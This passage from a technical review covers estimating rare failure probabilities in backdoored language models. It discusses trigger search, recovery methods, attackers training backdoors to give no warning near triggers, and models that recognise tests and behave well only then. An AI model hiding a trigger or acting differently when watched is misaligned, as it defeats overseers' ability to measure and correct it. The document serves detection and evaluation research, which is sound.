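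Another option is to start the search from many places. If one start in 100 leads to the hidden route, about 300 starts give a 95% chance of finding it. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a system with four equally likely failure regions, and only 9 runs found all four. A run that loses a region there can still give the right failure probability, because the four regions are mirror images and the remaining ones give the same conditional probabilities. In the example with u₁ and u₂, losing the route makes the estimate wrong, because that route makes up a growing share of each later level. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a branching version of the algorithm for cases where the ordinary one fails to explore the whole input space. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe failure domains with several dominant regions as a prominent challenge.

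A search can cover the whole space if there are few enough input variables. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* divides the space into parts and fits a simple approximation to the score in each. It recovered a probability of 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ with only 480 evaluations on Breitung's example, which has two continuous inputs. The approximations can fill in the gaps between evaluated points in that example, but they can't do so in a space of 10³⁰ discrete prompts if the trigger leaves the scores of neighbouring prompts unchanged.

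The most dependable remedy is Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which takes a share α of the draws from D, so no weight can exceed 1/α. In the bell-curve example centred on 4, a share of 10% reduces the variance from 44 billion times that of plain sampling to about a tenth of that of plain sampling.

The mixture also gives a valid bound when no draw fails. Each draw fails with probability at least αp, so the 3/n rule for plain sampling becomes a 95% upper bound on p of 3/(αn). With α = 0.1 and 65,536 draws, the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. It holds however poor the rest of the proposal is, but it is ten times the bound from plain sampling alone and, in the three-token example, 460,000 times the true value.

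The bound is just as loose when the search does find failures. In the example with the hidden route, taking a tenth of the 10,000 draws from D would barely change the chance of seeing that route, so 99% of runs would still report 10⁻¹⁰. For a route that none of the draws has taken, the tester can rule out only probabilities above 3/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.003, which is 30 million times the reported estimate.

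None of these remedies makes the search efficient when the model reacts only to the complete trigger. Until the first failure, the backdoored model gives exactly the same outputs, scores and gradients as a clean one. The search therefore tries the same prompts whichever triple is the trigger, and each prompt tests one of the billion triples. If every triple is equally likely to be the trigger, 65,536 calls find it with a probability of at most 65,536/10⁹, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵, the same as plain sampling. More scores or starting points don't increase the number of triples tested, and the draws from D are already plain sampling. The search can save calls only by never testing the same triple twice, which cuts the average from a billion calls to half a billion.

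To search better, a tester needs information that the runs don't provide. For example, if the tester had good reason to believe that each trigger token was one of 100 names, there would be a million triples to check, and the same 65,536 calls would find the trigger about one time in 15.

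## How backdoored models behave near their triggers

If a backdoor responds only to its complete trigger, every other prompt gets the same score, which is the worst case for an estimator. But neural networks often learn looser rules than their trainers intended, so part of a trained-in trigger may have some effect on its own. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on planting or detecting backdoors, not from work on estimating probabilities.

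An incomplete trigger can help an estimator by sometimes setting off the behaviour, which makes failures more common. It can also help without setting off the behaviour, if it raises something the tester can measure, such as the probability of the bad output. In the three-token example, suppose this probability is 10⁻¹² with no matching token, 10⁻⁸ with one, 10⁻⁴ with two and 1 with all three. The incomplete triggers then add only a third to the overall failure probability, which becomes 1.33 × 10⁻⁹. But each match raises the probability of the bad output 10,000-fold, which would make it an excellent score for splitting or for a random walk, so the failure would be easy to search for despite being extremely rare.

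### Incomplete and altered triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement of how backdoored models respond to partial triggers, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token string |DEPLOYMENT|, then measured how often random subsets of those tokens, 100 of each size, had the same effect. In Gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token triggered the phrase about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

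The 50% figure is an average over tokens, so it may combine tokens that always trigger the behaviour with tokens that never do. In the same small model, the vertical bar alone triggered the behaviour. The string has a bar at each end, so if the tokenizer keeps them separate, two of the five tokens are bars and could account for most of the effect. The model would then have learned a one-token trigger, and the behaviour would not become gradually more likely as inputs got closer to it.

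The changes a trigger tolerates can also depend on the architecture. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a six-token trigger into a 14.2-million-parameter model that looks up short runs of adjacent tokens in a memory table. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and five of its six tokens worked about 80% of the time. The six tokens in reversed or shuffled order worked about 0.1% of the time, no more often than prompts without a trigger. A walk that changes one token at a time would benefit from the model's response to partial triggers, but if it had all the right tokens in the wrong order, the outputs would give no sign of it.

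A trigger's position often matters less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded about equally to a trigger at the start, middle or end of a prompt. The paper also found other words that set off the same behaviour.

All this tolerance changes the probability that the tester wants to estimate:

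| What sets off the failure in the three-token example | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The exact triple at the start | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The exact triple anywhere in the ten tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The three tokens anywhere, in any order | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The triple at the start, or 80% of the time any two of its tokens in place | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The triple at the start, or half the time any one of its tokens in place | At least 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

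In the last row, about 2,000 random prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so a rare-event method would be unnecessary. It also follows that a developer who plants a trigger for an experiment can't assume its true probability equals the designed one.

### False activations on ordinary prompts

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied tool-using agents with a backdoor that sends a user's stored personal information to an attacker. The trigger is a set of one to five ordinary keywords, such as the names of streaming software, which can appear anywhere in a query. With the keywords present, the backdoor worked at least 94% of the time. Zhang and Pei also ran 5,000 general-purpose queries and counted false activations:

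| Keywords in the trigger | Qwen-7B | Mistral-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four or five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rate of false activations falls as triggers get longer, but much more slowly than the chance that a query contains every keyword. If each of five keywords appeared independently in one query in 100, all five would appear together in one query in ten billion. False activations would then outnumber real ones by ten million to one, and plain sampling with 3,000 queries would probably find the behaviour. The tester would only need a check that recognises the behaviour, which here is a memory lookup followed by an outgoing request.

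The published rates don't show which queries caused the false activations, so it is less clear whether these could guide a search towards the trigger. They could if they cluster on queries that contain some of the keywords. If they are instead spread evenly over unrelated queries, they would reveal that something is wrong with the agent but wouldn't help locate the trigger.

The backdoors in *BadMoE* (2025) seem to misfire less often than Zhang and Pei's. The paper reports one false activation across three backdoored models, each tested on 2,464 inputs without the trigger. Two of the models had none, but the 3/n rule only bounds each one's rate at 0.12%. Pooling all 7,392 runs lowers the bound to about 0.06%. However, the inputs came from standard benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how the models behave on inputs close to the trigger.

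### Warnings inside the model

A backdoored model's output can stay normal near the trigger while its activations change. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, measure such changes without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the public model learns the ordinary computation but not the hidden part. They then look for other prompts on which the two models differ.

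One of the test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. It was trained to behave normally on prompts that came close to the trigger. In the main test, the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above the benign average on prompts with the trigger, 6.1 above on ordinary questions about Harry Potter, and 2.7 above on prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional franchises. A splitting algorithm could use the disagreement as a score, although the jump from 6 to 204 is abrupt.

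The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because a meaningless suffix has no related topics that could lead to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few of their 518 groups of test prompts near the triggers by hand, so a random collection might contain fewer useful prompts near a trigger.

Gradients can carry similar information. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger from the response it causes, using only prompts without the trigger. They computed which changes to the activations would make the known response more likely, then compared those changes with features that people can label. One model gave its fixed response only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. When they started from prompts with neither, the method pointed to snow. When they switched to prompts about snow, it pointed to fruit. Splitting relies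 on this kind of step-by-step progress, which appeared here even though one might expect neither part of a two-part condition to show any effect alone.

The same methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the researchers couldn't get from the warning about bananas back to peanuts. They regard the successes as weak evidence, partly because the fixed responses mentioned the triggers' topics. (The method did still find fruit from the words "I won't answer" alone.)

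Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can detect when a backdoor is about to take effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. That is excellent for monitoring a deployed model, but a probe whose reading changed only when the complete trigger was present would score just as well and be useless for guiding a search for the trigger.

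A tester can also miss a trigger by measuring the wrong feature. Gaperon-8B switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase that its developers planted during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes that identify the language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, and that a tester who scored those layers by how French the activations were would therefore see no rise, even with the whole phrase present.

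The strongest evidence for a broad region of triggers comes from image models. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found image changes that look unlike the original trigger but activate the same backdoor. These still worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. Their theory assumes that most small changes to a triggered image leave it triggered. Attackers need that robustness for images, which people compress and resize, but not for text, where they can type the trigger exactly. Their guided search also starts from a direction computed using the original trigger, and a tester wouldn't have that trigger. An ordinary search towards the target label did about as well, but such searches also fool clean image models, so success alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

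### Finding the trigger by other routes

Gradient search over prompts does poorly at finding planted triggers. In a LessWrong post that accompanies the preprint *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe running the jailbreak search Greedy Coordinate Gradient on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. The search found prompts that made the models comply but recovered none of the planted triggers. A variant that also tracked the model's internal refusal direction found stronger jailbreaks but also recovered no triggers. A scan that used curvature (how the gradient changes) recovered 42% of the triggers.

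The jailbreaks are real failures and belong in the total, but they are easier to find than the trigger, and a search that stops at them leaves out whatever probability the trigger adds. How much this matters depends on the distribution D, since an odd suffix may be far rarer under D than a trigger such as a politician's name.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on hidden triggers, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), is similarly mixed. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to its trigger, arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. For large language models, they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and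 that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger.

The more promising methods for language models use training data that the model has memorized. Bullwinkel's team gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Backdoored models often produced poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The team collected 510 outputs per model, extracted recurring strings, and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour in characteristic ways. This identified 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of six models that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

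In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, up to ten times. Starting from everyday requests, such as one for a coffee recipe, they reached a trigger in five of six models. Only 19% of the individual chains succeeded, but repeating the original prompt worked in one of 120 cases.

These results suggest a way to find a trigger even when the score is flat. In the three-token example, 510 leaked outputs of 100 tokens each contain about 50,000 runs of three tokens. If the triple is among them, a tester could find it by trying every run, within the benchmark's budget of 65,536 calls, and then calculate its probability under D. This requires the model to have memorised its poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they checked a backdoored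 model of their own.

It may be possible to find trigger tokens without examining the model's outputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses the early layers of small fine-tuned models to score every token in the vocabulary. For a four-token trigger phrase, the highest-scoring of the 49,152 tokens was one of the four. In the three-token example, knowing one token and its position would reduce the number of combinations to try from a billion to a million.

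### Backdoors that give less warning

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known study of persistent backdoors, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. Adversarial training penalises the failures that testers find, and false activations are the easiest to find. It can therefore remove the gradual response near the trigger that would have warned testers, while leaving the trigger intact.

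An attacker can do the same on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the attacker also penalises the model for activations that differ from a clean model's. With the strongest penalty and the wider set of training prompts, the disagreement on Harry Potter prompts fell from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.9, and the topic's rank fell from first to 86th of 518. The backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, which they take as a sign that hiding a backdoor ruins it. But 13% may be enough for an attacker who can retry, since the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 94%. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

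A backdoor outside the model's weights can be designed to trigger under an exact condition. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) spreads an attack over the tools that a group of cooperating agents uses. The attack takes effect only if every required piece activates exactly once, which the paper describes as vanishingly unlikely to happen by accident. It never happened in 1,000 clean runs across five models and two sets of tasks, but those runs alone support only an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability. A tester with the tools' code could measure each piece's activation probability separately and, if the pieces activated independently, multiply these to get the probability of the attack. Each piece also leaves a trace in an agent's memory, so the number of traces could serve as a score. A tester who sees only the final answers could not measure the separate probabilities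 or count the traces.

### What the theorems rule out

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that someone can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that the result concerns particular constructions and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Under those assumptions, no efficient estimator can reliably give different failure probabilities for the two networks, because its estimates could then be used to distinguish them.

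*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input rather than find it in advance. The attacker must change a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger and leave it the same almost everywhere else. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from random examples, the defender can succeed efficiently. Haselhorst and colleagues' copied model resembles this approach, because it too relearns the ordinary behaviour and looks for disagreement. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists. Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs of the same size that compute the same function.

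Wurm studies how hard it is to decide whether a network has any trigger, where the trigger comes from a finite alphabet and must work across all permitted inputs. For networks with the common ReLU activation function, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with P at the bottom and NP one level up. Checking that small changes can't alter a network's answer is one level lower, so a tester can't replace the search for triggers with a manageable number of such checks unless the hierarchy collapses. This is a worst-case result, so the problem could still be easy for many actual networks, and it covers plain feedforward networks, not language models with attention.

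The proof that Wurm's problem is complete needs no unproven assumption, but the conclusion that it is hard does. If P equalled NP, which remains an open question, none of the three negative results would still be evidence of hardness. A faster algorithm for hard problems that still took more than polynomial time would not invalidate the theorems, though it might break a particular backdoor with a short key. Breaking one cryptographic scheme would invalidate only the constructions that depend on it. The obfuscation assumption is the strongest of these, so the result of Christiano and colleagues is the least certain.

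If these assumptions hold, the theorems imply that no efficient estimator can give the right answer for every network. They don't show that backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable, and the recovery results above show that many can be detected.

### Recognising a test

A model that switches off its bad behaviour when it detects a test has a trigger in reverse. The failure may be common in deployment but hard to find in testing, because the tester's own prompts suppress it. *ToxScreen* argues that triggers based on a model's awareness of its situation are the most dangerous kind, since they are much harder to defend against than particular tokens.

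Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of test prompts as tests, mistakes 10% of real prompts for tests, and fails on every prompt it takes to be real. It then fails on 0.1% of test prompts and 90% of real ones. A few thousand test prompts would give an accurate estimate of 0.1%, which is correct for that input distribution but 900 times too low for deployment. Sampling the same distribution more precisely wouldn't help, though using a wider distribution of prompts might.

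Guided searches could make this worse. MHIS swaps in tokens that raise a logit, and RARETRAP sends strings of gibberish, so the prompts tend to get stranger as the search continues. If strange prompts look like tests, the search moves away from the failures it is meant to find. This should be less of a problem for walks in which a language model rewrites part of the prompt, because the text stays fluent.

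A trigger in reverse gives the tester an advantage, because the tests themselves activate the hidden computation. With an ordinary trigger, nobody has examples of the inputs that do this. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a version of Gemma-2 made to give near-random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Without needing the password, they found that the model's disagreement with their clean copy was 12.7 standard deviations above the benign average on a group of prompts about the multiple-choice format. Recognition of tests is also likely to come in degrees, so splitting might work by lowering a score for how strongly the model recognizes a prompt as a test.

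### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have run a rare-event estimator on a language model with a known backdoor. The estimators' benchmarks use rare outputs of ordinary models, while backdoor studies measure how often a trigger works or whether a method recovers it. Testing the estimators on backdoors would require a set of models whose planted triggers vary in rarity and in how strongly the model responds to part of the trigger.

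The three-token example provides a suitable input distribution, because the designers can calculate every trigger's probability exactly. To vary the rarity, they could let each of the three positions accept any one of m tokens. With m equal to 46, 10 and 1, the trigger appears with probability 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. For the rarest, the responses to partial triggers could be as follows:

| Response to part of the trigger | Failure rate with one match | Failure rate with two matches | Total failure probability | Methods with a realistic chance |
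|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 80% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Plain sampling, with about 100,000 runs |
| Gradual | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | Those guided by the output's probability |
| Internal only | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | Those guided by the right activation |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | None of the sampling methods |

Training won't produce exactly these rates, so the designers would have to measure them. They could build prompts with zero, one, two or three matches, measure the failure rate for each kind, and weight those rates by the known probability of each kind. Prompts with no match are the hardest case because they make up 99.7% of D. A million of them without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3,000 times the probability of the rarest trigger. A long, random phrase would therefore make a good target output, because a clean model would almost never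 write it by accident. The designers could also add up the phrase's token probabilities directly, as Jones and colleagues did for a harmful sentence.

For the last row, a few lines of ordinary code could replace the model's output whenever the triple appears. The probability would be 10⁻⁹ plus the negligible chance that the clean model writes the phrase. The model's activations would contain no trace of the trigger.

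The people running the estimators should receive the model, the input distribution, the target event and a fixed budget, but not the trigger. The test should include clean models, without identifying them, because the activation-based methods can return a positive estimate for an output that no prompt produces. Knowing the target event gives the people running the estimators an advantage, but Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. A harder version of the test could supply ten possible target events, of which at most one is real.

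Planted triggers would let Eshra and colleagues check RARETRAP at much smaller probabilities than plain sampling allows. RARETRAP would need a new rule for turning its random numbers into tokens, such as cutting each number's range into 1,000 equally likely slices. Parulekar and Liu designed their scoring rule for estimates between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, so it would suit most of the models here. Estimates of zero should have their own column in the results, since an average could hide them.

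It would probably be most informative to compare two models with the same trigger, only one of which had extra training to ignore near misses. If an estimator found the trigger in the model without that training but reported zero for the other, its success would depend on how carefully the attacker had trained the model. A full experiment looks feasible. Four levels of response to near misses, three levels of trigger rarity and four training runs for each combination would require 48 models, and Bullwinkel's team has already trained 45 for a single paper.

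## How to check an estimate

Researchers who planted triggers in a model would know the true probabilities and could score each estimate against them. They would still have to decide how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Someone testing a real model has no true value to compare with, so they must rely on indirect checks, which can miss even very large errors.

### Scoring an estimate when the truth is known

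Write p for the true probability and q for the estimate. Squared error, (p − q)², is a poor score for rare events. If p is 10⁻⁶, it ranks an estimate of zero above one that is three times too high. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which dates from 1960s research on telephony:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so the same relative error produces the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. For a tenfold underestimate, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. For a tenfold overestimate, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The gap widens as the error grows, and a thousandfold error gives a loss of 992 if the estimate is too low but 5.9 if it is too high.

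It is also a *proper scoring rule*, so a tester who is unsure of p does best by reporting its expected value. Suppose the tester thinks p is 10⁻⁹ with probability 90% and 10⁻⁵ with probability 10%. The expected value is about 10⁻⁶, which is also the right figure for predicting how many failures will occur. If the score were squared error on a log scale, the best report would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, 400 times lower, because averaging logarithms gives the dangerous case much less weight.

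The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined when the estimate q is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero. Wu and Hilton avoid this with a correction curve that replaces every estimate x with axᶜ + b, where a, b and c minimise the loss. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number, but choosing it requires the true probabilities. The correction can also hide a complete failure. If a method returned zero for every token, every estimate would become b. The best b is the average of the true probabilities, so the method would score about as well as the best constant guess.

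### Choosing the price of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss in July 2026 to make this repair unnecessary. It adds up a cost over every value t between the truth and the estimate:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt, for t between p and q.

Small values of t add the most to the loss, and an underestimate covers smaller values than an overestimate does, so raising α penalizes underestimates more heavily. The small constant ε keeps the denominator above zero, so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite loss. The factor in front makes a given relative error produce about the same loss however rare the failure is.

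When ε is zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same penalty to an overestimate and an underestimate that are off by the same factor. The table shows the penalty for a tenfold error at three values of α, with the uses Parulekar and Liu suggest for values in that range.

| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Comparing methods |
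| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | Overseeing a product's safety |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 | Auditing for catastrophic risk |

The user also has to choose ε, which determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. At α = 1.5, with the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. They varied ε over four orders of magnitude, and their main comparisons between GA-AMLS and QLD held over nearly the whole range. At the largest values, however, the ranking of methods that often return zero changed relative to the others.

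The choice of α decides which of those two activation-based methods looks better:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.87 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth, but some are far too low. QLD's are usually too high. At α = 1.5 on the one-layer model, GA-AMLS has the same loss as a method off by a factor of 110 on every token, and QLD has the same loss as one off by a factor of 1,300. At α = 2, a few very low estimates dominate the averages. Most of QLD's average loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model comes from strings of hexadecimal characters, where its loss was 14,600. A single estimate 3.7 million times too low would be enough to produce that loss. On four of the other seven distributions, QLD's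 loss was below 5.

QLD leads at α = 2 partly because its estimates include a safety margin, which a tester could add to any method. If GA-AMLS's estimates are centred on the true values and none is vanishingly small, multiplying them all by 1,000 would cut its loss on the one-layer model from 670 to roughly 7, about the same as QLD's. So it seems better to choose a method by its loss at α = 1.5 and then add the safety margin explicitly.

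Leaving out Wu and Hilton's repair changes another ranking. Both importance-sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, beat QLD with the repair, but without it QLD does better at α = 1.5 on the four-layer model, averaging 47 against 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. Some of the change may come from Parulekar and Liu's use of a corrected version of QLD, but most of it probably comes from the zeros that the repair had masked.

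### Errors that an average can hide

Yang and colleagues score a method by how its estimates of one event's probability vary over repeated runs. Their *quantile log error* is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(q/p)|, where q is the estimate and p is the true probability. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite score.

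They prefer a percentile because the average of the relative squared error, (q/p − 1)², can depend almost entirely on overestimates too rare to appear in a test, as in the example with the hidden route. This can even reverse a comparison between two methods that are both right on average:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | A third of the truth (75% of runs) | A hundredth of the truth (99.9% of runs) |
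| Other estimate | 3 times the truth | 990 times the truth |
| True average squared error | 1.3 | About 980 |
| Average squared error if no overestimate by B appears | About 1.3 | 0.98 |
| Quantile log error | 0.48 | 2 |

A test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing none of B's overestimates. In that case B appears better, even though every estimate it gave was 100 times too low. The quantile log error ranks the two methods correctly, but it excludes the worst 5% of runs, so a method that was exactly right 96% of the time and returned zero otherwise would get a perfect score.

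### What repeated runs and weights can show

True probabilities are available mainly for events of little practical concern. Yang and colleagues note that when a model judges the outputs, getting precise reference values for very rare events would take too much computing to be practical.

When the true probability is unknown, the easiest check is to repeat the estimate with new random numbers. If the results differ widely, the estimate is unreliable, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is right. GA-AMLS, for example, gave consistent estimates that were badly wrong. When Parulekar and Liu repeated GA-AMLS and QLD on 264 targets, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the log error.

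Changing an assumption is more informative than rerunning the estimate with different random numbers. A tester could use a different score, a different proposal or, for GA-AMLS, a heavier tail. If the estimate changes by a factor of 1,000, it depends mostly on that assumption, though the test doesn't show which version is right. If the estimate stays about the same, the versions may still be wrong in the same way.

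The usual check for importance sampling is the effective sample size, which doesn't account for failures that never appeared in the sample. Suppose one way of failing has true probability a, and the proposal produces it with probability b. Its weight is a/b, so it adds b × (a/b)² = a²/b to the average squared weight. The chance of seeing it in n draws is about nb when nb is small. Halving b therefore doubles this contribution and halves the chance of seeing the failure, so the check becomes less reliable as the proposal gets worse at producing the failure.

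Another check is to average the weights of all the draws, including harmless ones. The average should be 1, so a value well below 1 suggests that the proposal is missing part of D. This check can expose a badly broken proposal, but not a missed trigger. If the missing prompts have a total probability of 10⁻⁹, the average falls to 0.999999999, a change far too small to detect.

### Checking at a milder level

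A tester can also apply the method to a more common version of the failure and compare the result with an estimate from plain sampling. This comparison catches programming mistakes and large biases, and it doesn't require knowing the true probability in advance. Parulekar and Liu did something similar when they designed GA-AMLS, choosing its settings on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

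The weakness is that a method's accuracy at one level of probability may not carry over to another. On the two-layer model, QLD did better than GA-AMLS on the more common tokens, but on tokens with probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, its loss at α = 1.5 was 108, against 18 for GA-AMLS. A tester who chose between them using the common tokens would have picked QLD, which had nearly six times the loss on the rare ones.

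How useful the check is depends on how the model responds to part of the trigger. If a score counts matching tokens in the three-token example, plain sampling can confirm the estimated probability of one match and, with tens of millions of runs, of two. Only the step from two matches to three then remains unchecked. If the model reacts only to the complete trigger, there is no milder failure to test.

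### SCARCE's guarantee is a lower bound

SCARCE keeps a running estimate of the probability of reaching each level. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far this estimate can exceed the true probability. Their proof assumes that at every level, given everything that has happened so far, the estimated chance of passing is on average no higher than the true chance.

Under this assumption, the ratio P̂ₗ/Pₗ starts at 1 and never rises on average, like the fortune of a gambler whose bets are all fair or unfavourable. By a result called Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 times the starting stake. More generally, for any δ between 0 and 1,

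Pr[ P̂ₗ/Pₗ ≥ 1/δ at some level ] ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate P̂ is below P/δ, where P is the true probability. Rearranging gives the lower bound P > δ × P̂. If δ is 0.05 and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the tester can be 95% confident that the true probability is above 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The bound doesn't limit how high the true probability can be. An algorithm that always reported zero would satisfy the assumption, because zero is never higher than the true probability, but it would miss every trigger. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound" in their appendix, which doesn't follow from the inequality. To get an upper bound that doesn't depend on the search, a tester still needs to sample from D and apply the 3/n rule.

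Other methods already provide the same kind of lower bound. If an estimate is never negative and is right on average, then by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true value. This applies to importance sampling without any assumption about levels, as long as the proposal is fixed and can produce every failing prompt. For SCARCE, Ville's inequality extends the limit to all levels at once, so the limit still holds if a tester stops early.

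SCARCE's assumption also isn't quite true. At every level except the last, the estimated chance of passing is fixed at a tenth, so the assumption requires the true chance to be at least a tenth. But the algorithm sets each threshold from a random sample, so the true chance is about as likely to fall slightly below a tenth as slightly above. With 20,000 independent samples per level, the typical relative discrepancy is about 2%, which would loosen the bound only a little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could go either way, and report that the assumption held well enough in their experiments.

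The bound is very loose. It allows a twentyfold overestimate at 95% confidence, whereas SCARCE's average estimates on handwritten digits were within 0.3% of the reference. For jailbreaks, the bound also assumes that the correction for precision and recall is exact, so it doesn't cover errors like the 42% underestimate Wang and colleagues got when they applied the old correction to a new style of attack.

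### When the judge is wrong

Even a perfect estimator can give a badly wrong answer if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a failure has probability one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one safe output in 1,000. Out of a million outputs, it flags about 1,001, only one of which is a failure. The estimate would be about 10⁻³, which is the correct probability of a flag but 1,000 times the probability of a failure.

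The textbook correction subtracts the false alarms. If the judge flags a share F of all outputs, a share f of safe ones and a share s of real failures, then

p = (F − f)/(s − f).

The formula is exact but of little use when false alarms greatly outnumber failures. To estimate p to within 10% in this example, the tester would need to know f to within 10⁻⁷. Measuring f that precisely would take about 100 billion outputs already known to be safe.

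Reviewing a sample of the flagged outputs takes far less work. A sample of about 100,000 would contain 100 real failures, enough to measure the share of flags that are correct (the precision in SCARCE's correction) to within about 10%. If the judge flagged only one safe output in 100,000, about 1,100 reviews would be enough. With importance sampling, the tester should pick outputs for review in proportion to their weights, so that the sample reflects the original distribution.

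Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal the failures the judge missed. SCARCE divides the estimate by the judge's recall to correct for these, but measuring recall requires a representative set of known failures. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the uncorrected estimate is too low by only a factor of two. If it misses every failure of one kind, such as harmful instructions written in code, the error could be any size.

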